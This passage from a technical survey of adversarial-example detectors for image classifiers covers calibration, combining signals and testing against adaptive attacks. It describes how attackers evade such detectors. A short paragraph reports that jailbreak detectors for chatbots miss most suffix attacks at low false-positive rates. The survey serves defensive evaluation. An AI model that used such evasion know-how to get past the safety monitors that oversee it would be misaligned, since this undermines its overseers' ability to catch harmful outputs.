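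For example, suppose the classifier labels an image "dog" with a logit of 8, against 6 for "cat". When noise is added, the average logits are 7 and 6.8, so "cat" has gained 1.8 relative to "dog". If "cat" gains 0.3 on average on legitimate dog images, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standardised result is (1.8 − 0.3)/0.5 = 3, which would be suspicious even though the label is still "dog". The shift towards "cat" also suggests that the image was originally a cat. Roth and colleagues use this shift to correct the label as well as to flag the input.

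They expect this to work because an attack tunes its changes to the exact pixels of one image, so adding noise makes those changes less effective. The logits then drift back towards the true class, whereas noise on a legitimate image doesn't push them in any particular direction. On CIFAR-10, they detected 99% of PGD examples with a budget of 8/255, at a false positive rate below 1%, and assigned the correct label to 92% of the adversarial images. On ImageNet, they also detected 99%, with a budget of 2/255.

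Later work cited in *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) used PGD with a custom objective to expose flaws in the test, contradicting Roth and colleagues' conclusion that even an attacker who knew about the test could not evade it. Such an attacker can include noise in the search and look for an image whose logits behave normally when noise is added.

### Comparing an image with many altered copies

*Be Your Own Neighborhood* (2022) introduced BEYOND, a detector that treats altered copies of an image as its neighbours and looks for abnormal relations between them. As well as comparing the classifier's predictions, it passes the image and its copies through a second network, trained on unlabelled images, and checks how stable the representation is. Like feature squeezing, it needs no adversarial examples.

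*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) compares BEYOND with several older detectors. On CIFAR-10, BEYOND had an AUC of about 0.99 against each of five static attacks, including PGD, CW and AutoAttack. LID reached only 0.68 on PGD and 0.56 on AutoAttack, even when its training data included the attack. The noise-based detector from *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Hu, Yu and colleagues) had an AUC of 0.91 on CW but only 0.59 on PGD. This fits the idea that noise mainly exposes images near a decision boundary.

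Part of BEYOND's advantage may come from the second network itself, because a static attack tunes its changes to the classifier, and those changes may not work as well on a different network. However, BEYOND adds 20.6 million parameters, about 12 times as many as the classifier has in this comparison.

A more recent detector of this type also shows why it helps to measure disagreement in more than one way. *AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) makes copies of an image with random flips, brightness shifts, blurring, compression and other changes. The flip score is the share of copies whose label differs from the original's. Inconsistency is the share of copies whose label differs from the most common label among the copies. If the original is labeled "dog" and all ten copies are labeled "cat", the flip score is 1 but the inconsistency is 0, which suggests an attack that any small change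 undoes. If five copies are labeled "cat" and five "dog", both measures are 0.5, and the image may just be ambiguous.

AEGIS combines such measures with a network that recognises types of attack. It had an AUC of 0.921 on Tiny ImageNet. However, it sorts attacks only into the types it was trained on, and Boughdiri and colleagues say adaptive attacks remain a risk.

### Consistency between layers

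To avoid the second network, Yun and colleagues looked for inconsistencies inside the classifier. They observed that an attack usually begins as a tiny change and grows sharply at a few layers. To check this, they compared clean images with altered copies at every layer, for twelve combinations of dataset and network. The growth exceeded its normal range at some layer for 88% of attacked images, but for 4% of images with harmless changes such as cropping. In attacked images, the largest jump accounted for 70% of the total growth on average.

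A detector has no clean original to compare with, so Yun and colleagues use two indirect tests:

- **Recovery.** Small networks, trained on legitimate images only, reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last layer before the logits. If an attack has made a large jump somewhere in between, the earlier activations no longer match what the last layer implies. The score combines the average error with a measure of how concentrated the errors are in a few layers.
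- **Augmentation.** The detector applies up to six learned changes to the image, chosen so that predictions on legitimate images stay stable while the internal activations still move. The score is high when the prediction changes a lot relative to the activations, and when the original prediction was already uncertain.

To combine the recovery and augmentation scores, the detector ranks each among the scores of legitimate images, converts the rank to the corresponding value of a standard normal distribution, squares both values and adds them. A recovery score at the 97.7th percentile becomes 2 and an augmentation score at the 84th becomes 1, so the total is 2² + 1² = 5. If the two scores were independent, 5% of legitimate images would have a total above 5.99. Squaring also makes an unusually low score count as suspicious, so an image can't pass just by being extremely stable.

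On CIFAR-10, the combined detector had AUCs between 0.96 and 1.00 against static attacks and used about an eighth as many extra parameters as BEYOND. On ImageNet, it had an AUC of 1.00 against PGD but 0.91 against CW, lower than BEYOND's 0.95.

The adaptive tests are less encouraging. Yun and colleagues report the share of correctly classified images that the system still handles safely, either because the label stays correct or because the detector flags the result. These are the results on CIFAR-10, with thresholds that flag 5% of legitimate images:

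| Adaptive attack | Layer-based detector | BEYOND |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal PGD, L∞ budget of 0.01 | 75.4% | 88.4% |
| Orthogonal PGD, budget of 8/255 | 33.7% | 13.8% |
| PGD on a weighted sum, budget of 8/255 | 21–23% | not reported |

Orthogonal PGD keeps the steps that fool the classifier from working against those that fool the detector. The weighted sum adds the detector's score, multiplied by a weight, to the attack's objective. It turned more than three quarters of the images into undetected errors. Yun and colleagues tried weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and the largest worked best, so this result may underestimate what an attacker could do with a larger weight.

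They also tested the weighted sum on an adversarially trained classifier, and the system handled 93% of the images safely. Much of that protection must come from the classifier, since the same detector handled only 21–23% safely on an ordinary classifier. In another test, an adversarially trained classifier labelled 56% of attacked images correctly on its own and reached 83% with the detector. That gain is better evidence for the detector than the 93% result.

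Some evidence suggests that an adaptive attacker's two goals conflict. On successful PGD examples, the change that would most lower the recovery score pointed largely away from the change that would most increase the classification error (median cosine −0.76). The system also resisted a gradient-free attack with 1,000 queries on 98% of images, but this is weaker evidence about adaptive attacks because the attack did not query the detector's score and so did not adapt to the detector.

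Harmless changes in the data can also set off the detector. With a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary images, it flagged 79% of pixelated images and 35% of noisy ones. Setting a new threshold on images of the same kind brought the rate back to about 5%.

### When does consistency add anything to confidence?

All these tests need extra passes through a network. The classifier's confidence needs none, so a consistency check is only worth running if it adds information that the confidence doesn't provide. Kalita and Singh (2026) studied this in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* with six mild changes: a rotation of 2°, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, weak noise, a weak blur and JPEG compression. The stability score in their Decision Consistency Framework is the mean of two numbers, the share of changes that leave the label the same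 and 1 minus the average change in the top probability.

They first show what has to happen for a label to change. Let the margin $\gamma$ be the lead of the predicted class $y$ over the runner-up, and let $\Delta$ be the shift in the logits $z$ that a change to the image causes. If another class $j$ catches up, then $z_j + \Delta_j \ge z_y + \Delta_y$, and therefore

$$\gamma \;\le\; z_y - z_j \;\le\; \Delta_j - \Delta_y \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert_2.$$

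With logits of 5, 3 and 0, the margin is 2. The smallest change that produces a tie moves the logits to 4, 4 and 0, a distance of 1.41.

A change of label thus depends on the margin and the size of the shift, and the classifier's output already contains the margin. Consistency adds information only if misclassified images shift differently from correctly classified images with the same logits. Among ordinary images with similar margins, the size of the shift separated wrong from correct predictions with an AUC of 0.515, barely better than chance. For detecting ordinary mistakes, the stability score had an average AUC of 0.819 on convolutional networks, compared with 0.876 for the top probability alone, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computing time.

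Adversarial examples should be an exception, because the attack has manipulated the logits and a mild change can partly undo the manipulation. Kalita and Singh predicted this before running the experiment. The table shows AUCs for telling clean images from attacked ones, averaged over 14 CIFAR-10 networks. The attack was static PGD, and a low value of each of the first three scores counted as suspicious:

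| Score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Stability, all six changes | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Stability, noise only | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Shift in the second-to-last layer | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The stability score clearly beats low confidence as a warning sign, but this comparison makes consistency look better than it is against this attack. Low confidence had an AUC of 0.02 because attacked images nearly always had a higher top probability than clean ones. A detector that flagged unusually *high* confidence would therefore have had an AUC of 0.98, and 0.89 at 4/255. The stability score does worse in both cases, and beats both high and low confidence only at the smallest budget. However, an operator can't count on attacked images having high confidence, because an attacker can stop the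 search at an ordinary level of confidence.

The noise row shows that relying on noise alone is risky. At larger budgets, attacked images were more stable under weak noise than clean ones, as one would expect if the attack had moved them deep into the wrong class. Roth and colleagues detected PGD at 8/255 with noise, but they measured logits, while the stability score uses labels and probabilities, which barely change when the margin is large. The last row of the table also suggests that the choice of measurement matters, since the same six changes gave a stronger signal when Kalita and Singh measured how far the changes moved the activations in the second-to-last layer.

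The change also has to suit the classifier. JPEG compression altered 22% of some networks' predictions on legitimate CIFAR-10 images, compared with 3% for brightness, even though brightness changed the pixels more. On 28 × 28 medical images, a 2° rotation changed nothing. When the score was used to detect ordinary mistakes, its AUC fell from 0.90 at the mildest of five strengths of change to 0.76 at the strongest.

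Kalita and Singh also derive a shortcut from the inequality. They measure the shifts on unlabelled calibration images and set a margin above which a mild change should almost never alter the label. At the 5% level, 23% of images exceeded that margin, and almost none of them changed label. An operator who wants to know which legitimate predictions are stable can skip testing altered copies of those images. The shortcut is unsuitable for detecting attacks, because a high-confidence adversarial example also has a large margin.

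Finally, they tested an adaptive attack that rewards the wrong answer for staying stable under the six changes. The results depend on the weight that the attack puts on stability:

| Weight on stability | Attack success, 4/255 | AUC, 4/255 | Attack success, 8/255 | AUC, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 0.81 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.67 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 6% | 0.09 | 9% | 0.05 |

Kalita and Singh read this as a trade-off in which an attacker can fool the model or keep the prediction stable, but rarely both. The last row supports this reading, although its AUCs mostly measure detection of failed attacks, which do no harm. The middle row is less reassuring because the attack at 8/255 still succeeded on 86% of the images, and the detector's AUC was only 0.67. Kalita and Singh tried only three weights, with one objective and 20 steps, and do not claim that the method withstands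 a determined attacker.

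## Setting the threshold, combining signals and counting the cost

LID, attribution and consistency scores all need a threshold before an operator can act on them. The operator can choose a false positive rate in advance and set the threshold using legitimate inputs alone. The detection rate at that threshold has to be measured separately, and it is often much lower than one would expect from the AUC.

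### A threshold from legitimate inputs

Take $n$ legitimate inputs that played no part in training, compute their scores and sort them from lowest to highest. For a target false positive rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the score with rank

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

and the detector flags any input that scores higher. With 1,000 inputs and a target of 5%, $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ is 950.95, so the threshold is the 951st score.

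Yun and colleagues give a short proof that this works. If a new legitimate input comes from the same source as the 1,000, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 ranks in the combined set. The detector flags it only if its score ranks in the top 50, which has a probability of 50/1,001, or just under 5%. The proof requires no assumption about the shape of the score distribution.

The lowest rate the rule can target is $1/(n+1)$. A target of 0.01% therefore needs 9,999 inputs, and the threshold is then the highest score among them. With fewer inputs, $k$ is larger than $n$, so there is no $k$th score and the detector can't flag anything.

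Ten thousand inputs are a bare minimum, because with so few, a single odd photograph can set the threshold. The rule keeps the false positive rate on target on average across possible calibration sets, but the rate for any one set can be well off. With 9,999 inputs and a target of 0.01%, there is a 14% chance that the true rate is more than double the target. Yun and colleagues measured this spread at a target of 5%. Over repeated draws, the standard deviation of the false positive rate was 2.0 percentage points with 100 calibration images and 0.6 with 1,000.

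An operator who wants more assurance can use the Neyman-Pearson rule, as *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) does. The rule sets the threshold at a score ranked high enough that the actual false-positive rate exceeds the target for at most 5% of calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration inputs and a target of 5%, the threshold is the 962nd score instead of the 951st. For a target of 0.01%, the rule needs about 30,000 inputs.

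Both rules assume that the operator fixed the score before calibrating and that future legitimate inputs resemble the calibration set. A thousand frames from one camera on one afternoon do not satisfy the second assumption if the detector will serve many cameras.

### Thresholds from known attacks

The 2018 LID detector and ML-LOO instead fit a logistic regression to both legitimate and adversarial inputs. Whether the obvious threshold, an output of 0.5, is sensible depends on the training mix. If half of the training inputs are adversarial, it is sensible only where half of the inputs in deployment are adversarial too. For this reason, Xu and colleagues did not choose the threshold with the best training accuracy.

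Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, add that the other settings of such detectors are also usually chosen using known attacks, and that the detectors often generalise poorly to new attacks. *Unity is strength* (2021) reports that the best number of neighbours for LID varied by attack. For a DenseNet on CIFAR-10, it was 60 against FGSM, 90 against BIM and 20 against DeepFool and CW.

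An operator can still use a score learned from attacks and set its threshold on legitimate inputs. This controls the false positive rate even if an attack is unfamiliar, but the detection rate may fall.

### How many alarms are real?

Suppose a service receives a million inputs, of which 100 are successful adversarial examples. A detector with a detection rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 5% gives these results:

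| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85 | 15 |
| Legitimate | 49,995 | 949,905 |

Only 85 of about 50,000 alarms are real, or one in 589. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag no more than 85 of the 999,900 legitimate inputs, a false positive rate of 0.0085%. In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs is adversarial, half of the alarms are real when

$$\text{false positive rate} = \text{detection rate} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

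A stricter threshold also lowers the detection rate, which makes the target harder to reach. If detection fell to 20%, the false positive rate would have to be 0.002%.

Wan and Yang tested several detectors near this range on a CLIP model that classified ImageNet photographs. They calibrated the detectors on 50,000 legitimate images, with a target false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Against a static PGD attack with a budget of 3/255, feature squeezing caught 21% of the successful attacks and an adapted version of GeoDetect's LID detector caught 22%. With 100 attacks in a million inputs, about one in 38 of feature squeezing's alarms would be real.

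Their own detector, VoteAlign, caught 99.97% of adversarial images and flagged 27 of 100,000 legitimate ones. At this base rate, only about 27% of its alarms would be real. VoteAlign had the advantage of training on 8,000 PGD examples with the same budget, and none of the attacks was adaptive.

### What a strict threshold costs

Xu and colleagues compared feature squeezing with MagNet, a detector built around an autoencoder trained on legitimate images. To make the comparison fair, they tightened feature squeezing's threshold until its false positive rate matched MagNet's:

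| Dataset | Detector | False positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Feature squeezing, usual threshold | 3.98% | 98.15% |
| MNIST | Feature squeezing, strict threshold | 0.40% | 78.75% |
| MNIST | MagNet | 0.40% | 95.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | Feature squeezing, usual threshold | 4.93% | 84.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | Feature squeezing, strict threshold | 1.28% | 61.88% |
| CIFAR-10 | MagNet | 1.28% | 50.46% |

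On MNIST, cutting feature squeezing's false alarms to a tenth made it miss eleven times as many attacks. Whether feature squeezing or MagNet performs better also depends on the dataset. MagNet takes more work to set up because it requires training an autoencoder, and an attacker can compute gradients through all of it.

Feature squeezing did not always meet its target false positive rate. On ImageNet, Xu and colleagues aimed for 5% and got 8.33%. They had only about 450 legitimate images for setting the threshold and another 450 for testing it, and a gap this large would occur by chance in about 3% of random splits. Selection may also have contributed, because they reported the combination of squeezers that detected the most attacks, which favours combinations whose thresholds happened to be too low.

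Whether a detector is worth its false alarms depends on how common attacks are and how much harm they do. Yun and colleagues tested their detector against FGSM on CIFAR-10. At a 1% false positive rate, it lowered the share of clean images handled correctly from 92.5% to 91.8% and raised the share of attacked images handled safely from 26% to 71%. By a rough calculation from these figures, if all errors count equally, the detector reduces total errors only when more than about 1.6% of inputs are attacks. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, an undetected attack would have to do about 160 times as much harm as a wrongly rejected image for the detector to be worth using.

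### Why a high AUC can hide a useless detector

Suppose every adversarial input scores higher than exactly 92% of legitimate inputs. The AUC is then high, at 0.92, but the detector catches none of the adversarial inputs at a 5% false positive rate, because the threshold lies above all their scores. At a 10% false positive rate, it catches all of them.

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to produce content it should refuse. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's internal representation with those of stored benign and malicious prompts. On Llama-3, it had an AUC of 0.918 against a family of attacks that add a suffix to the prompt, but it caught only 0.2% of them at a target false positive rate of 5%. On Llama-2, it caught 11% of the same family at a false positive rate of 5.4%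 and all of them at 7.6%.

At a target false positive rate of 1%, none of the four detectors using the model's internal signals caught more than 42% of attacks on average over twelve attack families, although their average AUC was as high as 0.96. Both AUC and averages over attacks can hide low detection rates, so a useful report gives the detection rate for each attack at a stated false positive rate.

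### When legitimate inputs change

Blur, recompression, a new camera or an unusual but honest request can all raise a detector's scores. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which deals with phishing and spam filters, gives a bound on the damage. If the total variation distance between the old and new legitimate inputs is $\varepsilon$, the false positive rate is at most $\alpha + \varepsilon$. (This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event, such as a score above the threshold.)

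The bound shows why strict thresholds are fragile. A 2% shift can raise a 5% false positive rate to at most 7%, but it can raise a 0.01% rate to 2.01%, about two hundred times the target. Yun and colleagues saw this pattern when they added strong random noise to legitimate CIFAR-10 images and kept those whose predicted label didn't change. On these images, a threshold meant to flag 5% flagged 17.5%, and one meant to flag 1% flagged 12.4%.

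Some changes harmed Yun and colleagues' detector less than pixelation did. Changes to brightness and contrast left its rate close to the 5% target, and blur raised it only to 6.5%. The effect of a given change also varies between datasets. Kalita and Singh found that weak noise altered 2% of predictions on photographs of scenery but 22% on small retinal scans, so an operator can't assume that a change that is harmless in one application will be harmless in another.

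Recalibrating on the new kind of input brings the false positive rate back down, but often reveals that the detector was never very good at telling the two kinds of input apart:

| Detector and new inputs | Threshold from | False positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID on satellite images | ImageNet photographs | 57.0% | 84% |
| LID on satellite images | Satellite images | 0.2% | 29% |
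| MTK on real users' prompts | Curated instructions | 23.6% | 97% |
| MTK on real users' prompts | Real users' prompts | 5.4% | 57% |

The satellite results come from Wan and Yang, who aimed for a false positive rate of 0.5%. The Llama-2 prompt results come from Tehabsim and colleagues, who aimed for 5%. Across four chatbots, MTK produced 2.3 to 5.4 times the intended false positives when calibrated on their curated set. They ruled out the set's small size as the cause because an equally small sample of real prompts gave a lower rate.

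The calibration set should therefore contain every kind of input the operator expects. In a related test, Yun and colleagues calibrated a statistic on noisy images only, and it flagged 66% of cropped images. When they calibrated it on cropped, flipped and noisy images together, it flagged between 4% and 6% of each kind.

A detector that judges whole batches of inputs can tolerate more change in the legitimate inputs. *USAD* (2026) describes one and tests it on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs collected in the same way as CIFAR-10. With a threshold that flagged only 1% of CIFAR-10.1 batches, the detector caught over 99.5% of batches of PGD examples. However, judging batches does not help against an attacker who sends one adversarial image among thousands of legitimate ones.

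### Recalibrating, and thresholds for each class

Retraining the classifier also changes the scores, even for the same inputs. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, describes a method used with security models at Cisco. It maps each new model's scores onto a scale where each value always corresponds to the same false positive rate, so that other software can keep its thresholds. In one test, the actual rate was within 2.3% of the intended one for targets from 10% down to 0.1%, and within 7.2% at 0.01%. These errors are relative, so at the 0.01% target the actual rate was between about 0.0093% and 0.0107%.

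Recalibrating on live traffic carries its own risk, because the sample may include adversarial inputs. If one input in 10,000 is adversarial, a sample of 10,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one. At a target false-positive rate of 0.01%, that input's score could become the threshold. Someone should therefore check the highest-scoring inputs by hand before using them for calibration.

A single threshold can also produce very different false positive rates across classes. With ten equally common classes, an overall rate of 5% can mean 1% for nine of them and 41% for the tenth. Raghuram and colleagues avoid this by comparing an input with legitimate inputs that received the same predicted label. They convert the input's score to a p-value, roughly the share of those legitimate inputs that score at least as high, so a p-value of 0.02 means the same for every class.

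Setting a separate threshold for each class requires more data. If 10,000 calibration inputs are spread evenly over 100 classes, each class has 100, and the lowest false positive rate the operator can target is about 1%. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the predicted class and can pick the one where adversarial examples are hardest to detect.

### Combining signals

The simplest ways to combine two detectors are to flag an input if either one fires, which is what taking the maximum of two comparable scores does, or only if both fire. Suppose each has a false positive rate of 5% and a detection rate of 85%. The result depends on whether they make the same false alarms and whether they catch the same attacks. Each cell gives the false positive rate, then the detection rate:

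| False alarms | Attacks caught | Either fires | Both fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Independent | 9.8%, 98% | 0.25%, 72% |
| The same | Independent | 5%, 98% | 5%, 72% |
| Independent | The same | 9.8%, 85% | 0.25%, 85% |
| The same | The same | 5%, 85% | 5%, 85% |

Two detectors can be combined by flagging an input when either one flags it, which works best if they catch different attacks but share false alarms. Requiring both to flag it works best if they catch the same attacks but have different false alarms. If the detectors always agree, adding the second doesn't change the result.

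In practice, detectors often agree. *TAD* (2022) combined several detectors for attacks on a network intrusion system by majority vote, averaging and a rule for pooling uncertain evidence. All three methods gave about the same results as a single detector, probably because the detectors gave the same answer on most inputs. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) found a more useful combination. Two of its three detectors shared many false alarms, but the third, which used histograms, raised most of its false alarms alone. Requiring another detector to confirm the third one's alarms would therefore remove most of its false alarms.

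VoteAlign uses this kind of confirmation, averaging three scores and then using a separate linear classifier to confirm each alarm. Confirmation cut false alarms from about 77 to 29 per 100,000 legitimate images and raised missed attacks only from 1.6 to 1.8 out of 3,066, averaged over ten training runs. Confirmation can only remove alarms, so the limit Wan and Yang set on the average score's false positive rate still holds.

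If both detectors have to fire to flag an input, an adaptive attacker needs to fool only one of them. If either is enough, the attacker has to fool both, but this may not be much harder. In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), Warren He and colleagues combined three detectors so that any one of them could flag an input, and found the combination not significantly more secure than its parts. Examples that fooled one detector often fooled the others.

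Taking the maximum also works badly when scores are on different scales. On CIFAR-10, for example, median smoothing largely sets feature squeezing's joint threshold. Converting each score to a p-value and taking the smallest would give the three squeezers equal weight. With three independent signals, each would then need a false positive rate of 1.7% to keep the total at 5%.

Fisher's method combines p-values that are only mildly suspicious. For $m$ independent signals, it computes

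$$-2\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ln p_i,$$

which follows a chi-squared distribution with $2m$ degrees of freedom on legitimate inputs. *ADDMU* (2022) uses it to combine two measures of uncertainty. If their p-values are 0.08 and 0.06, neither is below 0.05, but the sum comes to 10.7 and the combined p-value is 0.03.

Fisher's method raises too many false alarms when the signals are correlated. If the two signals are copies of each other, a nominal false positive rate of 5% becomes 9.3%, and a nominal 0.1% becomes 1%. For dependent signals, Raghuram and colleagues suggest the harmonic mean of the p-values. In the example above, the harmonic mean is 0.07, which would not raise an alarm. The operator can also treat the combined value as a new score and calibrate it on fresh legitimate inputs, which gives the right false positive rate whatever the correlation.

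Logistic regression can learn that one signal repeats another or is unreliable, but it needs examples of attacks, and its weights may work only for those attacks. Learned weights transferred poorly when Kalita and Singh combined confidence with consistency to find ordinary mistakes on noisy images. Adding consistency raised the AUC by 0.13 when the training data contained the same kind of noise, but by only 0.002 when it contained every type of corruption except noise. P-values are safer for an operator who doesn't know what attacks to expect.

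### What each detector needs

The table lists what a detector needs for one CIFAR-10 image, beyond the classifier's normal run and a calibration set:

| Detector | Extra runs of the classifier | Stored reference data | Attack examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID (2018) | None | Activations of 100 legitimate images at every layer | Yes |
| Spread of leave-one-out scores | 3,072 | None | No |
| ML-LOO | 3,072 | None | Yes |
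| SHAP signature | None, but one SHAP calculation | Reference inputs for SHAP | Yes |
| PASA | 1, and two attributions | None | No |
| Feature squeezing | 3 | None | No |
| Stability under six changes | 6 | None | No |

Besides running the classifier, LID has to find nearest neighbours at every layer, and larger reference sets take up more memory. Yun and colleagues calculate that 40,000 stored representations of 1,024 numbers each take up 24 times as much space as the 1.7 million parameters of their CIFAR-10 classifier. A detector that uses the activations directly, without a neighbour search, can be very fast. VoteAlign adds 2.6 milliseconds per image because it reuses features CLIP has already computed.

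Activation-based detectors such as LID suit an operator who has access to the network's internals, needs quick answers and seldom replaces the classifier. Feature squeezing suits one who sees only the output probabilities or often replaces the classifier, because a new classifier requires only a new threshold. But the squeezers must not change the predictions on legitimate inputs, which is hard to ensure for small or already degraded images. Attribution is easiest to justify when the system already computes explanations, for example for an analyst to read, or when there are few inputs to check.

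A detector that needs little compute can also select inputs for one that needs much more. Computing leave-one-out scores for a million CIFAR-10 images takes about 3.1 billion runs of the classifier. If feature squeezing first narrows these to the 5% that look suspicious, the total falls to about 157 million. The drawback is the same as for any rule that requires both detectors to fire. An attacker who gets past feature squeezing escapes detection, because the second detector never checks that input.

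## Testing a detector against an attacker who knows about it

Most of the detection rates so far come from static attacks, and many fell sharply when someone also attacked the detector. An operator needs to know how the detector does on the worst input the attacker may submit. No set of attacks can measure this exactly, but a careful series of tests gets closer than a single test.

### The tests in order

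1. **State the threat model.** Write down the distance measure, the budget and what the attacker knows. In one adaptive test by Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, for example, the attacker knew the model, the score and the rule for setting the threshold, but not the batch of legitimate images used for comparison. The budget must also be small enough to leave the true class alone. Raghuram and colleagues allowed an L2 change of 8.9 on MNIST, and Tramèr points out that the nearest digit of another class is on average much closer than that.
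2. **Fix the detector.** Train it, choose its settings, set the threshold on the calibration set and then leave everything alone. Anyone who retunes the detector for each attack is reporting on several detectors, as seems to have happened with AmI.
3. **Run static attacks at several confidence levels.** This shows whether the detector recognises adversarial examples when nobody is trying to hide them. The attacks have to be strong. Carlini and Wagner examined a detector that caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA examples, but only 81% of CW examples, with a false positive rate of 28%. If static examples already get through, the detector has failed and the remaining tests can only confirm it.
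4. **Try transferred examples.** This shows how much the detector depends on secrecy. Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, trained one system on each half, attacked the first and submitted the results to the second. With one detector in place, 98% of the attacks succeeded, the same share as without it, and the average change was only 4% larger. The tester should also record how many examples fool the second classifier.
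5. **Run adaptive attacks.** The tester should try several and count an input as lost if any of them succeeds on it.
6. **Report clean errors alongside.** Give the classifier's error rate and the false positive rate on untouched inputs, at the same threshold as the detection rate. Carlini and Wagner ask for at least the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate.

The fifth step is the hardest to standardise. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, runs AutoAttack on its entries so that results are comparable. Its maintainers also welcome adaptive attacks, but say that these take a lot of time and by definition cannot follow a standard procedure.

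### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner reviewed ten detectors from seven papers. Even against a static CW attack, six did much worse than their designers believed. Under adaptive attack, five added no robustness, three added a little and two helped only on simple datasets. The table shows five of the ten detectors, and its last column gives the average L2 change the attack needed without and with the detector.

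| Detector | Static CW attack | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class, MNIST | 98.5% caught | 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Network reading the convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 81% caught, 28% false positives | 0.17 → 0.23 |
| Kernel density, MNIST | Caught (no rate given) | 2.05 → 3.81 |
| Variation under dropout, MNIST | 75% caught | 2.05 → 3.68 |
| Blurring, MNIST | 80% lost their wrong label | No increase |

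Kernel density and dropout made attacks noticeably harder on MNIST, where the attacker needed changes large enough for people to start seeing them. Kernel density was useless on CIFAR-10, because 80% of the adversarial images scored as more typical than the originals. Dropout raised the required change there about fivefold, to 1.1, but the altered images still looked normal.

Another detector used principal component analysis, which writes an image as a weighted sum of patterns, ordered by how much the training images vary along each. Adversarial digits had unusual weights on the last patterns. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border of MNIST images, which is almost always black in a real digit and slightly grey in an attacked one. They found no such difference on CIFAR-10.

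The dropout detector also shows how a poorly designed attack can make a detector look fairly robust. It still caught 60% of the examples from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They found that the attack's objective was numerically hard to minimise and replaced it. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time against the same detector.

### Why a failed attack proves little

A detector might compute a smooth score between 0 and 1 and flag any input that scores above 0.5. Rounding the score to 0 or 1 before applying the threshold doesn't change which inputs are flagged, but it makes the score's gradient zero almost everywhere, so an attack that follows the gradient fails. The inputs that evaded the original detector also evade the rounded one, and an attack that searches differently could still find them.

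Nobody has to add such a step on purpose. Nearest-neighbour searches, rounding and random noise all make a score hard to optimise, which is why the failed attacks on LID and feature squeezing were weak evidence. Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that gradients are misleading, and Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, repeat them:

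- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the change succeeds less than 100% of the time.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Most of these results could not occur if the attacks were strong. A white-box attacker can always ignore the extra knowledge and run the black-box attack. An attacker with no limit on the size of the change can submit a real photograph of another class. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so the success rate should never fall as the budget grows, though it can level off near 100%. Success by random sampling is a matter of degree, and is suspicious mainly when the gradient attack failed on the same inputs.

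*Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework, automates some of these checks. It screens models for a gap between white-box and black-box results, with a threshold of 0.15, and repeats attacks under several distance measures.

But a defence can pass every check on the checklist and still look more robust than it is. Popovic and colleagues studied parametric noise injection, which adds random noise inside the network and had passed all five checks. They trained classifiers adversarially on 100 ImageNet classes with an L∞ budget of 4/255. Under PGD, accuracy was 50.9% without the noise and 60.6% with it. When they averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise at each step, which gives the attack a steadier direction, accuracy with the noise fell to 44.5%, below that of the plain network. The noise had only made adversarial examples harder to find. They recommend adding this averaged attack to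 the checklist, but warn that the extended checklist may still miss some cases.

### Robust risk with detection

The tests produce several rates, and it is easy to trade one for another. Robust risk with detection, the strict measure from the first section, combines them. Treat the classifier and detector as one system $f$ that outputs either a label or $\bot$, meaning "flagged". For a distance $d$ and a budget $\varepsilon$,

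$$R^{\varepsilon}_{\text{det}}(f) = \Pr\big[\, f(x) \ne y \;\text{ or }\; f(x') \notin \{y, \bot\} \text{ for some } x' \text{ with } d(x,x') \le \varepsilon \,\big],$$

where $x$ is a random legitimate input and $y$ its correct label. Flagging a clean input counts as an error, because $\bot$ is not $y$.

Suppose a system mislabels 70 of 1,000 clean images and flags another 50, and an attacker can turn 300 of the rest into unflagged errors. The robust risk is then 420/1,000, or 42%, and the robust accuracy with detection is 58%. A classifier without a detector has no flag output $\bot$, so its robust risk counts only the clean images it mislabels and those an attacker can make it mislabel.

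Few papers about detectors report this number. Tramèr estimates it from what they do report, using

$$R^{\varepsilon}_{\text{det}} \le \text{clean error} + \text{false positive rate} + \text{miss rate}.$$

The sum can count the same image twice, so the true risk may be lower. But the inequality holds only if the miss rate is for the worst permitted attack. When a paper reports only static results, Tramèr treats them as if they were worst-case and works out what would follow.

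### From a detector to a classifier

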